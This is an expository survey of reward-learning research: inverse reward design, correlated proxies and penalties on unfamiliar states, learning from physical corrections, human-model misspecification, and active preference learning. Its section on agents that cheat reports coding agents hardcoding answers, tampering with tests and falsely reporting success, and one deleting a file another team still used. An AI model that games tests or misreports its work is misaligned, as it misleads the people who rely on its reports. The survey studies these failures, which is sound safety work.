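Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and the robot can reach the target in four steps by crossing one lava cell or in eight steps by going around. Before observing the proxy, the robot assigns probability 1/2 to each of two possible true weights on lava, 0 and −10. No path in training touched lava, so both weights give the same w·F(q) for every proxy and the same Z(w). The two probabilities are therefore still 1/2 after the robot observes the proxy.

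| How the robot scores a route | Across the lava | Round the lava | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy taken literally | −4 | −8 | Across |
| Average over both weights | −9 | −8 | Round |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 | Round |

Averaging works here only because the robot gives the bad weight a high enough probability. If that probability were 0.3, the average for the short route would be −7 and the robot would cross. The worst-case robot would still go round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose worst-case planning because averaging discards the uncertainty that the inference worked to obtain: it gives the same plan as a single reward function with the average weights. Their planner draws a sample of possible reward functions from the robot's belief and picks the path whose lowest score across the sample is highest:

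best path = argmax over paths of (min over sampled w of w × the path's features)

Taking the minimum separately at each step worked better in practice. A minimum over the whole path accounts for every dangerous terrain only if a single sampled reward function penalises all of them. With a minimum at each step, it is enough for each dangerous terrain to be penalised by at least one sample, which can be a different one for each terrain.

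Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because only differences in reward are meaningful. Suppose that under one possible reward function two actions are worth 10 and 4, and under another they are worth 0 and 2. The worst cases are 0 and 2, so the robot picks the second action. Subtracting 9 from both values under the first reward function leaves the gap between the actions unchanged, but the worst cases become 0 and −5, so the robot picks the first. The group compared several ways to set the reference point. Measuring rewards against the average features of the training environment worked best, probably because the test maps closely resembled the training maps.

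### The Lavaland experiments

The experiments used a grid called Lavaland, whose cells were dirt, grass, lava or a target. Training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. Test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. The group compared how often a robot entered lava cells when it took the proxy literally and when it planned cautiously using each of the two approximations.

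In two simple versions, the robot could recognise each kind of terrain directly, and the group picked proxies at random. The first tested side effects by adding lava, which had not appeared in training. The second tested reward hacking. Two sensors always agreed on the terrain in training, but in the test the first registered lava as the target and the second registered it as grass. A literal robot whose proxy relied on the first sensor would head for the lava if the lava was nearer than the real target. Inverse reward design treats a proxy that relies on the second sensor as equally likely, so the cautious robot went to the cell that both sensors identified as the target. In both versions, the cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one.

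A real robot has no lava detector if nobody thought of lava, so in the harder version the terrain was hidden. The robot instead saw 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a bell curve that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to value the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2. The designer could either fit a linear formula from the raw numbers to these values, using 1,000 examples of the three known terrains, or train a classifier to name the terrain and then attach the values to the names.

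With the linear formula, the results resembled those of the simple versions. Many formulas fit dirt, grass and target equally well but give different values for lava, and the cautious robot avoided cells where the values differed. The classifier version was much harder for every method. The classifier had to label each lava cell as dirt, grass or target, so there was a good chance it would label at least one as target. Cautious planning can protect a robot only if its data show that something is unfamiliar, and these labels had lost most of the information that might have shown the lava was strange.

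### Splitting up the designer's job

Two papers from Berkeley the following year used the same inference to help the designer. The first dealt with tuning. A designer who adjusts a reward function until a robot arm behaves well in one kitchen often finds that it now misbehaves in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward function for each environment. The robot treats each one as independent evidence about a single true reward and multiplies the likelihoods:

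P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(p₁ | w) × P(p₂ | w) × …

Each proxy's likelihood uses the environment the designer wrote it for. The robot then plans with the average reward under the resulting belief, without the worst-case rule.

Unlike the Lavaland experiments, these studies used human volunteers. Thirty set the weights for five grid worlds with sliders, and sixty did the same for a simulated arm with seven joints that moved near a person, a table and a vase. Everyone tried both methods. The researchers measured *regret*, the true reward lost compared with the best possible plan, in environments the volunteers had not seen. Averaged over the two studies, separate design took 51.4 per cent less time and led to 69.8 per cent less regret, and volunteers rated it 84.6 per cent higher for ease of use. Treating the single reward function as evidence also improved its results, but separate design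 still did better.

Separate design had a smaller advantage over a wider range of grid worlds, reducing time by 25.7 per cent and regret by 43.6 per cent. It helped most when each world contained three or four of the five terrains, because with only two the trade-off was trivial, and with all five each world was as hard as the whole problem. The volunteers had an easier job than real designers, because Ratner and colleagues showed them the path they were supposed to produce.

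The second paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* by Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), has the robot choose which questions to ask. Its example is a program that buys plane tickets for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward function until the program picks the best flight available, a $7 nonstop, and considers the job finished. The program never wrongly chose an overnight flight, so she left them out of the reward function, and next time the program buys one. Inverse reward design alone can't correct this, since her final reward function shows only which flight she likes best.

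The remedy is to ask her to choose between two reward functions that both lead to flights she doesn't want. One would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the second, so the program learns that she cares whether a flight is overnight. If a designer never makes mistakes, picking the best of four reward functions has four possible outcomes, but comparing them in pairs can reveal their full ranking, and there are 24 possible rankings.

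The program chooses the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | true reward)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term favours questions whose answer the program can't predict. The second subtracts the uncertainty about Alice's answer that would remain even given the true reward, which steers the program away from questions she would answer more or less at random. The program can ask her to pick from a short list, or it can fix most of the weights and ask her to set one or a few.

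Mindermann and colleagues tested this on a flight-buying task and a navigation grid, with a million possible true rewards. Even randomly chosen small questions beat the original method after as few as five answers, and well-chosen questions did substantially better. Questions about simple weighted sums of features were also enough to infer a true reward that depended on interactions between features. These results are weaker evidence than Ratner's, because the study simulated its designers with the same Boltzmann-rational formula that the program used to model them. Questions about lava would not have helped Alice either, because testing reward functions in a training environment cannot reveal the weight of a feature that never appears there.

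### What the method requires

Inverse reward design assumes that the robot knows which environment the designer had in mind and how the designer expected it to plan. In Lavaland, the researchers supplied both. The robot must also solve many planning problems, and the true reward must be among those it considers. If Lavaland described each terrain by its red, green and blue colour values, for example, probably no weighted sum of the three would capture what Alice wants. The method also treats the designer's mistakes as random, but a real designer may make the same mistake every time.

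A robot that plans for the worst case avoids anything new, even something good like a pot of gold. Suppose the target is worth 10, each step subtracts 1, and the only route takes four steps and crosses one cell of unknown terrain that might subtract another 10. The worst case is 10 − 4 − 10 = −4, and standing still is worth 0, so the robot never moves. Hadfield-Menell's group considered stopping desirable when the robot has little idea what the designer wants, and expected that asking the designer would eventually do more good than caution. This is reasonable if someone is available to answer and new things are rare.

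Language models can now draft reward functions as code, but *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes writing them as labour-intensive. The inference is also hard to apply to the training of language models themselves, because their training environment is an enormous range of conversations and tasks, and finding F(q) for one alternative reward function could mean retraining the model.

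### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, kept the idea that a proxy is reliable only in familiar situations, but dropped the attempt to infer the true reward. They start from a *base policy*, an existing way of behaving that is acceptable if not ideal. For a chatbot, this is the model before RLHF. They call a proxy good if it correlates with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

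The definition needs both parts. An agent that maximises the opposite of what people want will do badly, but nobody would call its objective a proxy. There must also be a threshold for how bad the results are, because an agent with mediocre results has not necessarily hacked anything. An earlier definition counted a proxy as unhackable only if it was a multiple of the true reward, so almost every real proxy counted as hackable.

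One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true aim is to cut total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commuting time. When the researchers trained the autonomous cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic flowing freely but left the cars behind them waiting indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so the correlation seen in their driving did not cover that situation.

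The remedy is to penalise the agent for visiting situations that are rare under the base policy. If r is the correlation, and each gain is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, then:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the agent's situations and actions differ from those of the base policy. Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound falls to (1 − 1.2) / 0.8 = −0.25, and the agent may have done harm. The bound applies only if the agent never does anything the base policy would never do.

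RLHF already uses a similar penalty, based on a measure called KL divergence, to keep the trained model's responses close to those of the original. Laidlaw's group proposed comparing the situations the agent ends up in as well as its choices in each one. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a controller whose proxy counted the cost of insulin gave slightly less of it at each step. Each choice was close to normal, but over time the patient's blood sugar moved far outside the healthy range. The group also proposed replacing KL divergence with χ², which gives a much larger penalty for spending time in situations that are rare under the base policy. If an agent spends 10 per cent of its time in a situation where the base policy spends 0.1 per cent, that situation adds about 0.46 to KL divergence but 10 to χ².

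The table shows the true reward in five tests, where higher is better. The traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | RLHF | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
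| Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and choices | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

In the pandemic test, an agent set lockdown rules under a proxy that ignored their political downsides. In the tomato grid, a robot could stand in a sprinkler and make all the plants appear watered. Without a penalty, every agent did far worse than the base policy. With the χ² penalty, the diabetes controller did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward, but the pandemic agent still did far worse than one trained on its true reward.

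The improvement in RLHF was small, and that experiment used a larger reward model as the "true" reward and a smaller one as the proxy. For single replies, comparing situations is the same as comparing choices, so only the switch to χ² made a difference. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction to matter more for agents that hold long conversations or use tools. The table reports each method at its best penalty strength, which a designer can't find without measuring the true reward, although the new penalty worked over a wider range of strengths than the old one. The theorem compares two policies in one environment, so it covers an agent that seeks out strange situations, but not lava that appears only after training.

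### How often AI agents cheat

Coding agents have made reward hacking a practical concern. Automated tests are a proxy for working software, and MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that write the expected answers into their code or tamper with the tests, sometimes after being told not to. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five sometimes broke the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of runs. CyberScoop reports that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and that the researchers blamed training techniques.

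Rates in everyday use may be lower. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to update, then reported that the tests had been converted.

The security startup Gray Swan launched the most recent comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case that resembles Alice's lava, in which an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per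 cent, and OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

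## Learning from physical corrections

A designer writes a reward function before the robot starts work, but the people who live or work beside the robot usually discover what is wrong with it when the arm is already moving. The quickest remedy is to push the arm. Engineers have traditionally treated such a push as a disturbance. Some controllers resist it and hold the planned path. The most common approach, impedance control, makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper tied it to the path, so it gives way safely and returns when the person lets go. Because the plan never changes, someone who wants the robot to carry coffee closer to the table has to keep pushing the arm down.

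In 2017 Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey, Marcia O'Malley and Dragan proposed that the robot should learn from the push. People seldom shove a robot for no reason, so a push is evidence that the objective behind the planned path is wrong. They call such a push a *correction*. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) give the full account in *Physical Interaction as Communication* and note that the most general version of the problem is an assistance game. This work draws more on robotics than the assistance-game papers do. It builds on Losey and O'Malley's technique for changing a robot's path in response to a push, and Russell is not among its authors.

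### From a push to new weights

The robot starts with a guess at the feature weights and plans the path that scores best under them. Impedance control keeps the arm near that path but lets a person move it. When someone pushes, the software runs through a short cycle:

1. It records the push as a set of torques at the arm's joints.
2. It bends the planned path in the direction of the push and takes the bent path as an estimate of what the person wants.
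3. It compares the features of the two paths and adjusts the weights.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights.

The bending follows a simple formula:

bent path = planned path + μ × A⁻¹ × push

The number μ sets how far the path bends. The matrix A ties each point on the path to its neighbours, so a push at one moment shifts the points around it smoothly while both ends stay where they are. Without A, a single point would jump out of line and the rest would not move. The weights then change by

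new weights = old weights + α × (features of bent path − features of planned path)

where α is the learning rate. If a feature is higher on the bent path, its weight goes up.

This rule comes from the Boltzmann-rational model with an added term for effort, so the person is more likely to choose a bent path that has a high reward and lies close to the planned one. Once the normalising sum is approximated, the part of the log-probability that depends on the weights w is the reward of the bent path minus the reward of the planned path. Reward is a weighted sum of features, so this difference is w·D, where D is the bent path's features minus the planned path's. The robot chooses the weights that maximise w·D − |w − w_old|²/(2α), where the second term penalises moving far from the old weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = w_old + αD, which is the rule above.

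Suppose a robot is carrying a cup over a table with α = 0.5. On the planned path the cup's height is 0.6 and the path length is 1.0. Someone pushes the arm down, and on the bent path the height is 0.2 and the length 1.1. The weights change as follows:

- cup height: 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.6) = −0.2
- path length: 0.5 × (1.1 − 1.0) = +0.05

If the robot began with a weight of 0 on height and −1 on length, it now has −0.2 and −0.95. Suppose these are the only two paths. The high path scores −1.07 and the low one −1.085, so the robot still prefers the high path. A second, similar push brings the weights to −0.4 and −0.9. The high path now scores −1.14 and the low one −1.07, so the robot carries the cup low from then on without help. Because it has changed its objective as well as its path, it will also stay low over a second table that nobody has pushed it towards.

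Solving this exactly, as a POMDP in which the weights are hidden, is far too slow for an arm that must react while someone is holding it. Losey and colleagues take three shortcuts. The robot plans as if it will know the true weights at the next step, so it never acts only to gain information. It keeps one best estimate of the weights instead of a range of possibilities, and it reasons about whole paths instead of a choice for every situation. In a small simulation, the method with these shortcuts had a normalised regret of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for a slower method that kept a full belief over the weights.

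The shortcuts have a drawback that this comparison doesn't show. In the off-switch game and in inverse reward design, the robot's uncertainty about its objective made it deferential or cautious. A robot with a single estimate has no such uncertainty. It still yields when pushed, but only because of its spring-like controller, which works the same way whatever that estimate is.

Ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, tried the method on an arm with seven joints. In one task the robot failed to keep a cup upright, in another it carried the cup too high, and in a third it carried the cup over a laptop. The researchers could not observe each participant's preferences, so they showed everyone the path to aim for. Participants did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that used impedance control alone. With the learning robot, they pushed for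 less time and with less total force, and the arm kept closer to the desired behaviour. All three differences were statistically significant. The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale, where higher is better.

| What participants rated | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Robot understood what they wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Robot needed little effort from them | 1.25 | 5.10 |
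| Robot worked with them | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Robot's response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The fall in effort matters more than the ratings, because a robot that cannot learn was bound to score badly on understanding. The fall shows that ordinary people's pushes carry enough information for a crude update to work. The learning robot was no more predictable than the one that could not learn, and one participant remarked that after a hard push it seemed to "fall into another mode".

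### Unintended learning

In the example, the person wanted a lower cup and had no preference about path length, but the robot also became more tolerant of long paths. Losey and colleagues call this *unintended learning*. It is hard to avoid on an arm with many joints, where someone who pushes down to lower a cup may also tilt it. The person then has to make further corrections to undo what the robot wrongly learned.

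They address this by assuming that each push is about one feature and updating only the feature that changed most. In the example, height changed by 0.4 and length by 0.1, so the height weight moves by −0.2 and the length weight stays at −1. After two pushes the high path scores −1.24 and the low one −1.18, so the robot again switches to the low path, but this time without learning to accept detours. A later push can still change a different feature. The rule depends on scaling the features so that their changes are comparable, and it will pick the wrong feature whenever the accidental change is larger than the intended one. In a simulation with a clumsy person who tended to pull the cup towards themselves, the rule reduced the average number of time steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56.

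Results with twelve participants were mixed. In one task only the cup's height was wrong, and in the other both its height and tilt were. When both were wrong, updating one feature at a time produced final weights much closer to the true ones than updating all features at once. When only the height was wrong, updating one feature at a time helped keep the tilt correct but left the height further from its target. In both tasks it made fewer changes in the wrong direction, and participants said they had less to undo. However, the two methods showed no significant overall difference in how well the arm carried out the task, or in how long or how hard people pushed.

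### Corrections that belong together

Both update rules treat every push as a separate event. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), a joint project of Sadigh's Stanford lab and Losey's lab at Virginia Tech, describes a task where this goes wrong. Two robot arms are carrying a bag of groceries to the wrong place. A person can push only one arm at a time, so the first push squeezes or stretches the bag, and a second push on the other arm restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push alone concludes that the person doesn't care about the bag.

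Waiting until the end and looking only at the final path avoids this mistake, but then the robot learns nothing during the task. The final path may also be a poor guide, because some stretches of it have the bag in the right shape and others have the arms in the right place. Li and colleagues instead give the whole sequence a score. They add up the reward of the path after each correction, with less weight on earlier ones, and subtract the total effort of the pushes. The Boltzmann-rational model then applies to sequences:

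P(sequence | weights) ≈ exp(score of sequence) / exp(best possible score)

The best possible score is the highest that any sequence of the same number of pushes could have earned under those weights. Finding it is slow because the software must search over both when and how to push, so it does this beforehand for a set of candidate weights and stores the results. During the task, the robot only has to score the pushes it has received.

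Nine people each corrected the two arms in five trials, and the robot had to infer which of three reward functions they wanted. It was right 82 per cent of the time when it considered the sequence of corrections, 53 per cent when it used only the final path, and 31 per cent when it treated each push separately, which is no better than guessing. The figures varied widely between participants. In a browser version with 15 people, the final path was almost as informative as the sequence when there was one robot to correct, but much less informative when there were two. The order of corrections matters most when no single push can produce what the person wants.

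### When no feature fits

All these methods assume that the robot's list of features includes whatever the person cares about. If it doesn't, the robot still picks the weights that best fit the push, and learns something false. Milli's group had found in 2017 that missing features can make a learning robot perform worse than an obedient one. Andreea Bobu, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, worked with Bajcsy, Fernández Fisac, Dragan and another co-author on how a robot could detect that features were missing.

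Researchers usually fix the reliability parameter β in advance. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot estimate it along with the weights. If some set of weights explains the person's behaviour well, the estimate of β is high. If the behaviour looks almost random under every set of weights, the estimate is low for all of them, probably because the robot lacks the right feature.

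For pushes, the robot compares the effort the person made with the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ × (size of push² − size of smallest push²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, seven for this arm, and λ is the penalty on effort. Take λ = 1 and a push with a squared size of 10. If the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 9, β is 7/2 = 3.5, and the person seems to have been trying to change one of the robot's features. If the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 3, β is 7/14 = 0.5. Most of the effort then went in a direction that the robot's features can't explain, as when someone twists the cup upright and the robot's only feature is height.

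The robot uses recorded pushes from people whose aims the researchers knew to convert β into a probability that its features explain the new push. It then multiplies its update by that probability. With a probability of about 0.1, a change of −0.2 in the height weight would shrink to −0.02. Twelve people tested this on tasks where the robot either had or lacked the feature they needed to correct. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β had significantly lower regret than one with a fixed β, and participants noticed less unintended learning. The two robots did equally well when the feature was present. Estimating β kept the robot from learning a false preference but did not teach it the missing one. A designer could also have the robot stop and ask.

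Related features can make this check fail. In a test with demonstrations, 12 people moved the robot's arm to keep a cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. It correctly reported low confidence for one starting position. For another, some of the paths also happened to stay clear of a laptop, and the robot became confident that people were trying to avoid the laptop. Bobu and colleagues point out that richer models will make this worse, since a robot with more possible explanations will more often find one that fits. It would then need much more varied evidence to discover that none of them fits everything.

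Bobu and others later let people teach the missing feature directly. In Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), a person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above a laptop, to a place where it is weak. A neural network learns a function whose value decreases along these paths, which they call *feature traces*. The traces are ambiguous in the same way as a push, because moving the arm away from the laptop also moves it away from the table's edge and from anything next to the laptop.

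*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, October 2026) proposes moving the laptop instead of pushing the robot's arm. The robot repeats the same motion in a virtual scene while the person rearranges the objects until the motion is acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, only the object that moved can explain the edit. The person can also swap a full cup for an empty one to show that the contents matter, which no push on the arm could express.

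Ngui and colleagues tested several neural networks on a scene where the robot should avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. None of the networks could tell the two objects apart when they learned from traces of the arm's motion. When they learned from edits to the scene, a network that received the arm's position relative to each object learned nearly the right region to avoid. Networks that had to work out these relations themselves marked too wide an area, and FERL could not connect the feature with the laptop. The researchers made all the edits themselves and have yet to test whether ordinary users would choose informative ones. The earlier studies suggest that people's corrections are often messier than the methods are designed to handle.

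### One formula for many kinds of behaviour

By 2020 the Berkeley lab and its collaborators had treated demonstrations, pushes, written reward functions and off-switch presses as evidence about what a person wants. Jeon and colleagues showed that the Boltzmann-rational formula covers all of them. Each option is matched to a robot behaviour, a step they call *grounding*, and has the same reward as that behaviour. They call the choice implicit because people often don't think of themselves as choosing. Someone who lunges for the off switch is not comparing two paths, but the robot can interpret the action as a choice between them.

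| Behaviour | What the person could have chosen | What the choice corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two paths | The chosen path |
| Demonstration | Any possible path | The path they took |
| Correction | Any possible push | The planned path, bent by the push |
| Off switch | Pressing it or doing nothing | Stopping here, or finishing the planned path |
| Written reward | Any reward function they might have written | What the robot does with it in training |
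| Instruction | Any instruction that fits the task | All the paths that obey it, equally likely |

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug. If the person minds this, finishing the path is worth −3, and if not, it is worth 2. Stopping is worth 0 either way. With β = 1, a person who minds presses the switch with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−3)) ≈ 0.95, and one who doesn't with probability 1 / (1 + exp(2)) ≈ 0.12. If the robot started with even odds, a press raises its belief that the person minds to about 0.89. The off-switch game was about whether a robot would let someone stop it. Here the robot also learns from the press to avoid rugs in future.

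The options a person chooses from matter even when they give instructions in plain language. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but it can rule out that reading by considering what else the person could have said. If they had wanted it to stand still, they would have said so. The same reasoning applies to the kind of feedback a person gives. If they could have nudged the arm but switched it off instead, the robot can infer that a nudge would not have been enough.

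Because every kind of behaviour gives a likelihood in the same form, the robot can multiply the likelihoods together and learn from all of them at once. It can also work out which kind of behaviour to ask for next. In the paper's tests, demonstrations were most informative when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. The framework, which drew a good deal on work with people pushing robot arms, was by then also circulating among alignment researchers. Jeon and colleagues thank Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, for comments on a draft, and acknowledge funding from Open Philanthropy.

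The paper also states the weakness of the approach. The robot never sees the options a person was choosing from in a demonstration or a push, so the designer has to specify them and can get them wrong. If the model of the person is wrong, the robot may end up with a worse reward function than one written by hand.

### The model of the person

An argument from outside robotics suggests that this weakness is fundamental. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could learn about someone's aims from behaviour alone, without assuming anything about how rational the person is. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which contains all the person's skill and biases and turns the reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour.

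Imagine a woman who always walks round a rug. At least four pairs predict exactly what she does:

| How she plans | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Well | A clean rug |
| As badly as possible | A dirty rug |
| She does the same thing whatever she wants | Nothing |
| She takes whatever action pays most at once | To perform exactly the actions she performs |

Watching her for longer does not help, because the argument holds even if the observer knows exactly how she behaves. For any reward function, there is some planner that would produce her behaviour from it. Whatever the robot then does for her, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function consistent with everything it has seen.

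Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any pair that fits can generate the woman's behaviour with one short extra step, so no pair can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself. The two strange pairs at the bottom of the table consist of that description and a line or two more, so they are among the simplest. The pair with the dirty rug is the sensible pair with two minus signs added, so those two are almost equally simple. A sensible account has to include a lot of detail about human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, so it is probably longer than the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the earlier steps for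 any reasonable programming language, but they argue for this last step without proving it.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about each other's aims and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. A machine needs some of these too, which the two researchers call *normative assumptions*. The Boltzmann-rational model already contains one. Reversing the signs of β and all the rewards leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so behaviour alone cannot show whether a person tends to choose what they like or what they hate. Robotics researchers rule out the second possibility by requiring β to be positive. This is a reasonable assumption about people, and the impossibility result no longer applies once a designer has assumed enough.

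The practical question, then, is how much harm a slightly wrong assumption does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the human model's error by KL divergence, which here compares the probabilities the model gives to a person's actions with the true ones. The discouraging theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person for whom the model stays within that limit but whose true reward function is far from the one the robot infers. The squared error in the inferred weights exceeds half its maximum possible value. The proof constructs a person with an odd preference for exactly the actions that appear in the data, and not for similar ones.

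Real people are unlikely to be like that. The encouraging theorem assumes that behaviour responds smoothly to reward. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better never switches them to vanilla. Then

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

where c measures how sharply behaviour depends on the weights. With c = 0.5 and a model error of 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.04 on average, and halving the model error halves the bound. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation task where the assumption fails, so a designer can't take it for granted.

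They tested the relationship on grid worlds with simulated people who were short-sighted or too confident of their control, and on a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. Ten volunteers played a version of the game, and most failed to allow properly for gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate the volunteers, then changed the robot's model of the player step by step from a near-perfect player to this imitation. The error in the inferred landing site fell steadily as the model changed. In these tests the robot had only one number to infer. The theory also assumes that the data determine a single true reward function, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. A small error in the weights can also lead to a large loss in a new environment.

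The bound guarantees that better models give better inferences, but not that the Boltzmann-rational model is good enough. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that it often isn't. In randomly generated tasks and a driving simulation where people had a different bias, a robot that assumed they were Boltzmann-rational made much worse inferences than one that knew their bias. In many cases the robot did much better once it assumed the right type of bias, such as short-sightedness, even if it was wrong about the bias's strength.

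This is the most useful reply to the objection, since psychologists know far more about the kinds of mistakes people make than about how strongly each one affects a particular person. But someone still has to specify the kind of mistake. In 2019 Rohin Shah, Dragan and two colleagues tried to have a machine learn people's biases from demonstrations across many similar tasks. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's group concluded this was difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

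## Learning rewards from comparisons

To learn from a push on its arm, a robot has to infer what else the person could have done. If the robot instead shows two options and the person picks one, the alternatives are already known. Comparisons are also easier for people to give. Few people can steer seven joints at once or rate the safety of a manoeuvre numerically. Drivers can demonstrate how they drive, but they may want a car to drive them differently.

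*Preference learning* fits a reward function to people's choices between two examples of a machine's behaviour. HRI researchers used it to teach robots, and RLHF, now a standard way to train chatbots, starts with the same kind of choice. The dates and citations suggest that both drew on the same earlier work, rather than RLHF coming from HRI.

### Choosing what to ask

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had the robot design its own questions. Each question shows two short drives by the same car. Both start from the same situation, and the other car on the road moves the same way in both, so only the first car's driving differs. If D is the feature totals of drive A minus those of drive B, and w is the reward weights, the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 becomes:

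P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·D))

The robot begins with every set of weights up to a fixed length equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after each answer.

A choice between two options carries at most 1 bit of information, as much as the toss of a fair coin, so the questions have to be good ones. The robot looks for the question that will remove the most *volume*, which is the amount of its belief that an answer rules out. It can't know the answer beforehand, so it assumes the less helpful one. The score for a question then comes down to the smaller of two probabilities, both averaged over the robot's current belief:

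score = min(P(person picks A), P(person picks B))

The best question is therefore one where the robot assigns equal probability to both answers. Suppose there are four equally likely objectives and the person always answers correctly.

| How the question splits the objectives | Volume score | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| Two and two | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Three and one | 0.25 | 0.81 bits |
| Four and none | 0 | 0 bits |

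Identifying one of four equally likely objectives takes 2 bits. A two-two split always leaves two objectives, so it gains 1 bit and 1 bit remains. A three-one split identifies the objective immediately a quarter of the time, but otherwise leaves three, which take log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits to tell apart. On average, 0.75 × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits remain, so the gain is 0.81 bits. Even splits always find the objective in two questions, while starting with a three-one split takes 2.25 on average.

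The robot picks the best question one at a time, without considering what it might ask later. Leaving aside errors in sampling and search, this method still removes at least 95 per cent as much volume as the best possible strategy if it asks about three times as many questions.

### The driving experiments

Sadigh's Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the tests. The reward had five features, which covered staying on the road, keeping to a lane, speed, heading and distance from the other car. A simulated user with known weights answered the questions. Sadigh measured how closely the inferred weights matched the true ones in direction, on a scale where 0 is the starting point and 1 is a perfect match.

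The robot learned significantly better when it designed its questions than when it used randomly chosen situations or picked the best question from a fixed set. After 200 questions, its estimates were close to the true weights. Designing questions from scratch helped only because each one had to show drives that a car could make. When Sadigh let the robot ask about differences in features without producing any drives, choosing questions carefully still helped, but choosing them from a fixed set was enough.

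Volunteers then answered ten questions each, with the robot starting from a reference set of weights. They preferred the driving learned from their answers to driving based on altered weights. But most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the study did not show that people could use the method to tailor a car's driving to their own taste. Sadigh attributed the similarity to the limited features and the simulator.

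### Questions people can answer

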